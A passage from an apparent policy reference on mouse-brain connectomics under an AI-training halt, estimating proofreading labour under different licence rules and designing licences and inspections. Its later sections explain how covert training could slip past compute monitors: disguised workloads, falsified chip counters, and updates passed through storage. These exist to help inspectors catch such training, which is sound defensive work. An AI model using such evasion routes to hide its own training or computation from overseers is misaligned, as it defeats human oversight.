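Suppose there are 10,000 uncertain pairs. In the test set, 20% of the pairs belonged together, so 2,000 of these would. At the accuracy that Huang and colleagues report, the network would select 2,000 pairs, of which 1,800 would be correct. People who checked only that selection would find 90% of the true joins for 20% of the work. (The paper's conclusion describes this as a 20% reduction in time, but the abstract and the arithmetic both give 80%.)

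The team then applied the network to about a million loose fragments that nobody had examined. The network attached 200,000 of them to proofread neurons, and the team accepted these joins without checking each one. They chose a threshold at which they expected fewer than 3% of the joins, or 6,000, to be wrong. A person can place about 200 such fragments a day, so doing this by hand would have taken about four person-years.

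That is about a tenth of the labour that went into the male fly map, but the project did not finish a tenth sooner, because people would probably have left most of these fragments alone. Instead, the map became more complete, and the share of synapses with an identified neuron on both sides rose by 1.3 percentage points.

Autoproof depends on retraining more than most tools do. Huang and colleagues intend it to learn from each new batch of corrections during a project, and they leave transfer to other datasets for future work. A frozen copy might help with a dataset from another male fly, but nobody has shown that it would help with one from a mouse.

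#### NEURD and RoboEM

NEURD suits a halt much better because people wrote most of its rules by hand. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes how NEURD converts the surface of a neuron into a graph of branches, each annotated with features such as its width and spines. NEURD then applies rules to find arrangements that real neurons rarely have. In the MICrONS data, it removed axons that the segmentation had wrongly attached to dendrites and split axon branches at points where too many met.

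These corrections make up the 164,000 automatic edits mentioned above. If each had taken a person as long as extending an axon, the total would have been about 6.6 person-years. NEURD also replaced some of the manual proofreading for *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*. People proofread all the neurons on the sending side of the connections, removing wrong branches and adding missing ones. NEURD cleaned up the rest by removing wrong branches.

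A laboratory could rewrite NEURD's rules for a new species without training a model, so NEURD should remain available even under a restriction that permits only frozen models. However, *ConnectomeBench* points out that hand-written rules can fail on irregular data.

RoboEM is a convolutional network that traces a neurite by steering along it, turning to avoid the membranes. It can continue past a point where the segmentation broke off, and Huang and colleagues credit it with improving segmentations of mammalian tissue. It is not yet known whether such tools need to be large, which is the important question for a licence. Among the projects still to do, Zanichelli and colleagues list measuring how the accuracy of automated proofreading grows with model size and training data. Until someone has done this, nobody can say how much a parameter cap would slow reconstruction in the long run.

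Researchers are still producing new methods for false merges, including *ContactCut* (November 2026). A halt that allowed retraining but no new designs would leave the tools in this section usable but stop work on new methods.

### General models as proofreaders

A halt on new general AI might leave existing general models in use. They could then proofread with just a prompt and no further training.

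In the 2025 *ConnectomeBench* tests, general models did surprisingly well at interpreting images of 3D neuron fragments seen from three sides, though they had never trained on the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified what kind of object a mouse fragment was with 82% balanced accuracy, against 59% for an image network that the team had trained for the purpose. o4-mini correctly chose which of two candidates, if either, continued a neuron 83% of the time on fly tissue and 79% on mouse tissue.

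Li and colleagues used the microscope images themselves and also tested synapses, which a laboratory has to proofread as well. The most encouraging result for a frozen-only rule came from fly synapses, where the task was to identify which of two neurons was sending the signal. Gemma 4 12B, an openly available model, scored 83.2% with just four worked examples in the prompt, while the best specialist network scored 82.6% after training on 170 labelled pairs. On mouse synapses, specialists trained on 3,000 pairs reached 95.6%, and no general model passed 67% with examples alone.

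A frozen general model can compete where labels are scarce, but even its better scores are too low for corrections that no one checks. The best prompted model reached 76.4% on mouse split errors. If 200 of 1,000 candidate pairs belonged together, and the model were equally accurate on pairs that belong together and pairs that don't, it would make 153 correct joins and 189 false ones, leaving the map worse. At 95%, the level the models reached after fine-tuning on the full dataset, it would make 190 correct joins and 40 false ones, which could be useful if a person checked them.

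The closed models in this test were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their makers have since released stronger ones, so a halt that began now would leave better models for proofreading. Access could still be a problem, because a closed model is available only as long as its owner keeps running it, whereas a laboratory can store an open one. *ConnectomeBench* ran its open models on four H100s, well below the draft's limit of 16.

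Allowing fine-tuned add-ons would matter far more than the choice of model. On merge errors in new species, the best adapted model made about a third fewer mistakes than the best specialist network.

### The four rules compared

The next table compares how four possible rules would affect the reconstruction of a mouse brain, assuming 1,000 full-time proofreaders. That is 34 times as many people as worked on the male fly, and more than twice as many as Zanichelli and colleagues estimate work directly on brain emulation worldwide. At $70,000 each, they would cost about $70 million a year. The frozen-only rule has two rows because its effect depends on whether the laboratory has PATHFINDER's weights.

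| Rule | Assumption | Person-years (low) | Person-years (high) | Years of proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen models only, without PATHFINDER | Labour as estimated for older methods | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100–300 |
| Frozen models only, with PATHFINDER | Twice the present errors | 7,200 | 36,000 | 7–36 |
| Retraining of existing designs | Present errors | 3,600 | 18,000 | 4–18 |
| New small models, trained on microscopy alone | Half the present errors | 1,800 | 9,000 | 2–9 |
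| No limits | A third fewer errors again | 1,200 | 6,000 | 1–6 |

The last two rows are guesses about research that nobody has done yet. PATHFINDER cut errors tenfold and MoGen cut them by 4.4%, so halving them would fall between those two results. The final row assumes the same advantage that general models had on merge errors in new species. That could be a large underestimate, because an AI agent that did the whole job reliably would bring the labour close to zero. It could also be an overestimate, since the general models had no advantage on split errors.

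Every row is based on the assumption that labour is proportional to errors. In practice, people also spend time checking places that turn out to be correct, so a better network saves somewhat less labour than the table suggests.

The largest gap is between the first two rows. Whether a laboratory obtained a copy of PATHFINDER before the halt would matter much more than later licence terms. A frozen-only rule would slow reconstruction more the earlier it started. If it had begun in 2024, mouse projects would have been limited to what the first row describes.

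Allowing laboratories to retrain existing designs would save 3,600 to 18,000 person-years compared with keeping models frozen, or about $250 million to $1.3 billion in wages. That benefit is large, and most of the training runs need less than a hundredth of the computing at which the MIRI draft requires approval.

The value of new designs is harder to judge because imaging takes about five years in the Wellcome estimate, and proofreading can go on at the same time. Berg and colleagues proofread each of the three main parts of the male fly as it became available. On the low figures, 1,000 people using present designs could keep up with the microscopes, so a ban on new designs would cost money but add hardly any time. On the high figures, it would add nine years.

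#### What single limits would cost

The effect of the limits discussed in the last two sections can be estimated in the same way, from a baseline of 3,600 person-years (18,000 for the figures in brackets). Excluding networks pretrained on photographs would raise errors by perhaps 10% at most, adding no more than 360 person-years (1,800). Excluding synthetic shapes like MoGen's would add 157 person-years (about 800). A cap of 100 million parameters or a ban on text input would add nothing for a mouse brain at present, because small specialist networks are as accurate as larger ones on tissue they have trained on.

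A narrow definition of segmentation could slow reconstruction more than all of these together, because it would exclude PATHFINDER's shape model. Nobody has published how much of the tenfold improvement depends on that model. If it accounted for half of the improvement on a logarithmic scale, removing it would roughly triple the errors and add about 7,800 person-years (39,000).

For a fly, the differences are manageable. Doubling the errors would add 33 to 44 person-years of proofreading, which 29 full-time proofreaders could complete in about a year and a half.

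### Barcodes instead of better networks

If regulators restricted networks, laboratories could try to make the images easier to trace. PRISM's protein barcodes are the most developed attempt.

Matching barcodes can reconnect axons across a missing slice of tissue. A better network can't do this, because the images contain no evidence of which axon on one side continues as which axon on the other. This could matter a great deal for a mouse brain, where some tissue will almost certainly be lost.

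PRISM is still far from working on a whole mouse brain. Its pilot study covered 10 million cubic micrometres, one fifty-thousandth of the brain. Payne and colleagues found that 80% of the cells they examined had a unique barcode, and they estimate that the brain contained about 100,000 different barcodes. With 70 million neurons in the brain, about 700 would share each barcode. The software compares only fragments that are near each other, so neurons can safely share a barcode if they are far apart, but long axons pass close to many other cells. The team hopes to reach millions or billions of barcode combinations.

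In December 2024, Payne predicted an entire mouse connectome within five years, based on about tenfold annual increases in both the imaged volume and the variety of barcodes. He expected the cost to fall at least a hundredfold. Payne leads the organisation developing PRISM, a method that Zanichelli and colleagues describe as unproven at scale.

Barcoding would also be a poor way around a ban on training. PRISM uses one network to clean up the barcode signal and others to find the neurons and their boundaries, and all of them had to be trained on barcoded tissue. Networks made for grey electron-microscope images have no input for 18 extra colours. The plan requires adding more proteins, but under a frozen-only rule a laboratory could use the pilot's networks but not adapt them to the new proteins. Barcodes could replace larger or more general networks only if the halt allowed laboratories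 to train small new ones.

Barcodes would probably reduce the 3,600 person-years by less than the eightfold gain in PRISM's pilot, so more than 450 would remain. The pilot compared barcodes with a single-colour light-microscope image, not with PATHFINDER. Barcodes and PATHFINDER probably fix many of the same errors, so their gains would not simply multiply.

### Delays that no AI rule affects

Imaging would take years under any of the restrictions. The Wellcome estimate, as Asimov Press summarises it, assumes 20 electron microscopes running in parallel for about five years, or 100 microscope-years. The MICrONS Consortium needed about six months on five microscopes to image roughly one cubic millimetre. At that speed, 500 cubic millimetres would take 1,250 microscope-years, or more than 60 years on 20 machines. The five-year figure therefore depends on microscopes about 12 times as fast. Multi-beam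 machines, like the 61-beam microscope that Han and colleagues used, could plausibly reach that speed, but a project would still have to buy and run them.

Cutting the tissue is another risk. According to Payne and colleagues, nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions. The MICrONS tissue was segmented as two separate parts after a change of knife, and all the proofreading so far has been in the larger part. Cutting a whole brain would involve hundreds of times as many chances for something to go wrong.

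Funding is another constraint. In a 2020 commentary, about two dozen authors called for the resources to map a mouse brain, and the Simons Foundation (2021) compared the necessary collaboration to the search for the Higgs boson. Wellcome's report describes the map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, and the Asimov Press summary estimates that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Payne adds that storing the raw images in a commercial cloud would cost more than $1 billion.

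If PATHFINDER performs as well on a whole brain as it did in its test, imaging and storage will become the larger part of the budget. Together they would cost at least $1.3 billion, while the remaining proofreading would cost between $250 million and $1.3 billion at $70,000 per person-year. A halt on AI would not change the cost of imaging or storage.

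## Writing and checking a licence

A workable system would leave training below 10²² FLOP free, give a standing permission to larger networks that fit a published definition, and require individual approval for everything else. Inspectors should spend most of their effort on the clusters that run finished networks over whole brains, because such a cluster could hide far more forbidden training than a small laboratory could do openly. (Except where a source is named, the sums in this section are calculations for this reference.)

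### Three forms of permission

The MIRI draft agreement provides a basis for each form of licence in the table. A class licence could be a carve-out with a presumption of approval.

| Form | Work for the laboratory | Wait | Main risk of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence below a threshold | Keep its own records | None | Splitting a large run into small ones |
| Class licence for a defined type of model | File one declaration per project | Days, if approval is presumed | Passing off other work as segmentation |
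| Case-by-case approval | Submit all code and data, host inspectors | No fixed limit | Officials delaying or refusing for political reasons |

An exemption requires almost no work from regulators, and it suits networks as small as these. Its weak point is the definition of a run, because a laboratory could train one network in stages and count each stage separately. The threshold should therefore apply to the sum of all stages that continue from the same weights.

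Case-by-case approval gives the closest control but takes a lot of labour. Suppose 200 laboratories each train ten networks a year, and each application occupies two inspectors for a week. Inspection would then take 80 person-years a year. Under a class licence, checking one declaration in twenty with the same care would take four.

Any laboratory can exploit a loophole in a class licence's definition. Scher and colleagues would also let the treaty's agency pause a whole class of training runs if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, so a problem with one network could stop every laboratory. The licence should therefore end such a pause after a fixed time unless inspectors find the same problem elsewhere. It could also fix its limits for several years, so that a cut in the general threshold would not interrupt a mouse connectome project.

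Drafters have little to copy from in existing proposals. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. Four include approval before training and two include licences for developers or users, but the comparison has no category for class licences.

For a laboratory, the procedure would be:

1. Add up the FLOP of all planned training, including trial networks.
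2. If the total is below 10²², train without asking and keep a log.
3. If it is higher, compare the project with the class licence and file a declaration if it fits.
4. If it doesn't fit, apply for individual approval.
5. Count the chips separately, and book a monitored facility if the project needs more than 16 H100-equivalents.
6. If the network contains a new part that would work equally well on text, ask the agency about it before starting.

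### A sample class licence

These limits would apply to one project, including all the networks it trains to trace neurons and find synapses.

| Item | Limit | Real system behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10²³ FLOP, including trial networks and the training of any starting weights | The first flood-filling network took at most 3.4 × 10²⁰ in 16-bit equivalents, so about 290 such networks would fit |
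| Parameters | 100 million, added up over networks that pass information to each other | MALA, a large affinity network, has 84 million |
| Training data | Permitted data as defined earlier, with at most 10¹¹ voxels of unpublished images | The flood-filling network's labelled blocks held 1.3 × 10⁸ |
| Inputs | Up to 32 image channels, a mask, neuron shapes and a fixed list of settings, but no text | PRISM images 18 barcode proteins and five synaptic ones |
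| Outputs | Up to 16 numbers per voxel, or a score for a join or a shape, all trained to match measurements of tissue | Affinities and local shape descriptors together take 13 |

The compute limit could not be much higher for projects that start from published weights, because the draft bans further training of pre-halt models above 10²³ FLOP. The data limit depends on how much a person can inspect. Someone viewing one tile of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels per second would need about 26 hours to view 10¹¹ voxels. Published datasets need no limit of this kind because inspectors can confirm them by checksum.

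The output limit also permits synapse detection. The detector Mohinta and colleagues include in Catena outputs four numbers per voxel, one a score for the receiving side of a synapse and the other three a vector pointing to the sending side. MoGen would fall under the separate category for generators.

### Two applications

#### A retrained flood-filling network

A laboratory wants to trace neurons in a zebrafish. It plans to train 40 trial networks of half a million parameters each and has labelled 50 blocks of tissue, each 150 voxels on a side. If every trial uses as much computing as the 2016 network could have used, the total is 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the project needs a licence.

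It passes easily. The blocks contain 7,500 slices, which an inspector could view in about two hours. The network takes an image and a mask and outputs one probability per voxel. The reviewer should still ask whether another network drafted the labels and, if so, whether people checked them.

The laboratory might not need a licence. The 1.4 × 10²² figure assumes chips running at peak speed. Forty networks like the one trained on a gaming card would take only 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by a direct count of operations.

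#### A large vision model adapted to microscopy

The second laboratory wants to adapt a vision model with a billion parameters, which a company trained on two billion photographs before the halt. The laboratory would train it further on a million microscope images, going through them ten times. If the model divides each picture into 1,000 patches, the original training took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP and the adaptation would take 6 × 10¹⁹. (The model is invented.)

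This application exceeds the parameter limit tenfold and breaks the data rule. Yet under the MIRI draft alone, the laboratory could go ahead without asking permission, because the adaptation uses far less than 10²² FLOP. The regulator therefore has to decide whether the class licence only gives large runs a quicker route to approval or also restricts small ones.

It should probably only give access to the quicker route, because training public weights on images of tissue adds little to their general abilities. Scher and colleagues likewise aim only to prevent large modifications to released weights. The scientific benefit is also modest, perhaps 10% fewer errors.

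If a stricter halt also required approval for small runs, a reviewer could ask the laboratory to show that its starting weights match the published ones and that the adapted model saves proofreading time compared with a small network trained on the same tissue. The reviewer should refuse a request to train a new vision model on photographs, because that would create new general abilities.

### Checking the training

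Inspectors can already review code and data, visit a laboratory and interview its staff. Most technical methods for proving what a chip did are still being researched. Much of that research is about how rival states could check each other without revealing their models and data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists small computing clusters that both sides could trust with such secrets among the things still to be built. Connectomics hardly has this problem, because a neuroscience laboratory could give its code and images to the inspector.

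#### Stored checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the network's weights saved during training. An inspector can pick two successive checkpoints at random, repeat the training between them and see whether the result matches the second. The 2016 flood-filling network's developers saved a checkpoint every hour. Repeating one hour of that training would take at most about two hours on a single H100 in the same 32-bit arithmetic, and two weeks of hourly checkpoints would fill only 0.6 gigabytes.

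Catena makes this kind of check easier because it fixes the random seeds used in training and packages each tool with the software it needs. Results will still differ slightly because chips can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The inspector therefore needs a tolerance. Baker and colleagues also treat detecting code and data designed to defeat partial re-runs as an open problem.

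#### Metering

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers meter each customer's computing by the method used earlier for training runs, multiplying chip time by peak speed and utilisation. Sixteen H100s at 30% utilisation for two weeks would perform 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, a little over half the 10²² threshold. A laboratory can already log these figures, but the inspector has to trust the utilisation it reports.

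An outside power meter does not solve this, because the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured this variation on Nvidia A100 chips in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* In the worst case, a power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity at its declared precision. That figure fell to 5.9% under the tightest restrictions considered, which include re-running the declared work under observation.

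Counters built into the chips can distinguish training from other work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2% accuracy with this method, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. An owner who controls the machine could also falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that hardware proof of what a chip ran needs more research and development before regulators can rely on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building compute limits and licences into the hardware, but acknowledges that these modifications are not ready either.

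#### Unrelated tasks

Because a flood-filling network cannot answer questions as a chatbot can, an inspector can test it by freezing it, attaching a small output layer, and training only that layer to recognise everyday objects or printed letters. The inspector then repeats this on a copy with random weights. The licensed network should do somewhat better, because edges look similar in all images, but a large advantage would suggest that it had learned from undeclared data.

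There seems to be no standard test of this kind for segmentation networks. A regulator could set the pass mark by testing networks it already accepts, such as the published ones in Catena. The adapted vision model should be compared with its original weights, since it could already recognise objects before it was adapted.

### Checking a whole-brain run

Segmenting a mouse brain by flood-filling would take about 3,300 H100s two years. If the 5.9% bound also held for H100s, a power meter could miss up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work, 12 times the level at which the draft bans training. Nobody has shown that an operator could use all of that compute, but the amount is too large to rely on a meter alone.

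Article VII of the draft therefore lists several methods, including resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-runs of declared work.

#### Unchanging weights

The weights don't change during inference, so an inspector can take a checksum of them at the start. Catena divides a volume into independent chunks and records the status of each one. The inspector can rerun a random sample of chunks with the declared weights and compare the results. As with the sampling of training images, checking 300 random chunks would probably expose an operator who had faked 1% of all the chunks.

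Affinities should match within a small tolerance. Flood-filling is harder to check this way because a tiny rounding difference can push a mask value across the 0.9 threshold and change the path of the trace. Baker and colleagues think exact repetition is feasible if operators use integer arithmetic and the same rounding rules.

These checks prove that the declared work took place, but the chips could also have done other work. The inspector could measure how fast one chip segments tissue and look for a shortfall across the cluster. However, 1% of the cluster's capacity over two years is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and ordinary faults and disk delays could easily hide a shortfall of that size.

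#### Traffic between chips

Network traffic is a stronger check because it limits how many chips can join a hidden training run. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) explains that groups of chips training one model have to exchange updates after every step, whereas groups that only run a model need very little communication.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated the bandwidth needed for Llama 3.1, a language model with 405 billion parameters. A group of 128 H100s would send and receive 131 gigabytes per second during training, but would need only about 85 kilobytes per second for text when running the finished model. Even after allowing for training methods that communicate 10,000 times less, they could still suggest an illustrative limit of 125 kilobytes per second.

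That limit would make segmentation impossible. At 30% utilisation, 128 H100s would read about 0.6 gigabytes of images per second for flood-filling. For an affinity network, they would read about 60 gigabytes per second, nearly half the traffic of the Llama training run. Scher and Thiergart recognise that image tasks may need separate treatment, such as extra oversight of the chips involved.

In connectomics, inspectors could limit where the data goes instead of how much there is. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard Nvidia design in which chips communicate with each other over one network and with storage over another. Since the chunks of data are independent, inspectors could nearly shut down the network between servers and leave the storage network at full speed. Chips could still pass training updates to each other through storage, so they should write their results to a store that they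 can't read during the run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a cluster's traffic for later checks, but the design is only schematic so far.

Chips inside one server would still have fast links. Eight H100s at 50% utilisation could perform 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in two years, which is enough to require approval but not enough to be banned. Inspectors would therefore still need to make spot checks, although the largest hidden runs would be impractical.

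#### Patterns in the power supply

Training on many chips makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging updates. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from this rhythm, but only in simulated data. Other work with a regular cycle also triggers their detector. Segmentation could trigger it if all the chips started equal-sized chunks at the same time, so the operator should stagger the start times.

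A sensor on each chip's power cable could instead compare the current with a recording of the permitted work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one chip running a small language-model architecture. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained undeclared training. The test did not include segmentation, but segmentation should be easy to record because it repeats the same work for months.

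Scaling up the monitor would be difficult. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, and at that rate monitoring 3,300 chips would produce about 375 an hour. It also failed without warning if training had contaminated the original recording, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

### Signs of a false application

A false application is likely to contain inconsistent quantities. The applicant may request far more computing than the network and the number of voxels require, or insist on fast links between servers for a task that divides into independent chunks. Code for processing text would be another sign. Once the project is running, it should read the whole volume and produce a segmentation that proofreaders use.

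Staff would also notice violations. Baker and colleagues list the people who would know about different kinds, including the researchers, their managers and the staff who run the cluster. Interviews and whistleblower programmes can start without new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a loyal team.

Most discrepancies will be honest mistakes, such as a forgotten trial network. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed if necessary by a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. They reserve precautionary shutdowns for extreme cases.

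### Published weights and code

A regulator can withdraw a licence but can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the final tests should come before publication. After those tests, a licensed network should normally be public, along with its code, checksum and training record. Other laboratories could then reuse it instead of training their own, and outsiders could test it for undeclared abilities.

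Sharing methods needs more care than sharing weights, because Article VIII of the draft forbids publishing, teaching or otherwise sharing banned research. A laboratory that accidentally found a much cheaper way to train general models would have to report it through a secure channel, which Article IX requires each country to set up. The licence should set a deadline for the agency to answer, so that an unclear case doesn't block a neuroscience paper indefinitely.

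### The burden on small laboratories

A training log is enough for runs below 10²² FLOP. A compulsory licence at that scale would mostly burden honest laboratories, because one person with a gaming card can train a flood-filling network, and a cheat with a few chips would not apply for a licence. Koopmanschap and Barten find that small hidden facilities are the hardest part of an agreement to police, and they leave consumer graphics cards out of their analysis.

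A class licence might take a laboratory a week of paperwork per project. That is reasonable for a search over dozens of networks but excessive for each small round of fine-tuning, so one declaration should cover all the retraining in a project. Universities could share the work by publishing approved code and datasets that others can cite in their declarations.

For a whole mouse brain, thorough checks are cheap compared with the project. Ten resident inspectors at an assumed $200,000 a year each would cost $4 million over two years, about 3% of the $120 million estimated earlier for flood-filling alone.
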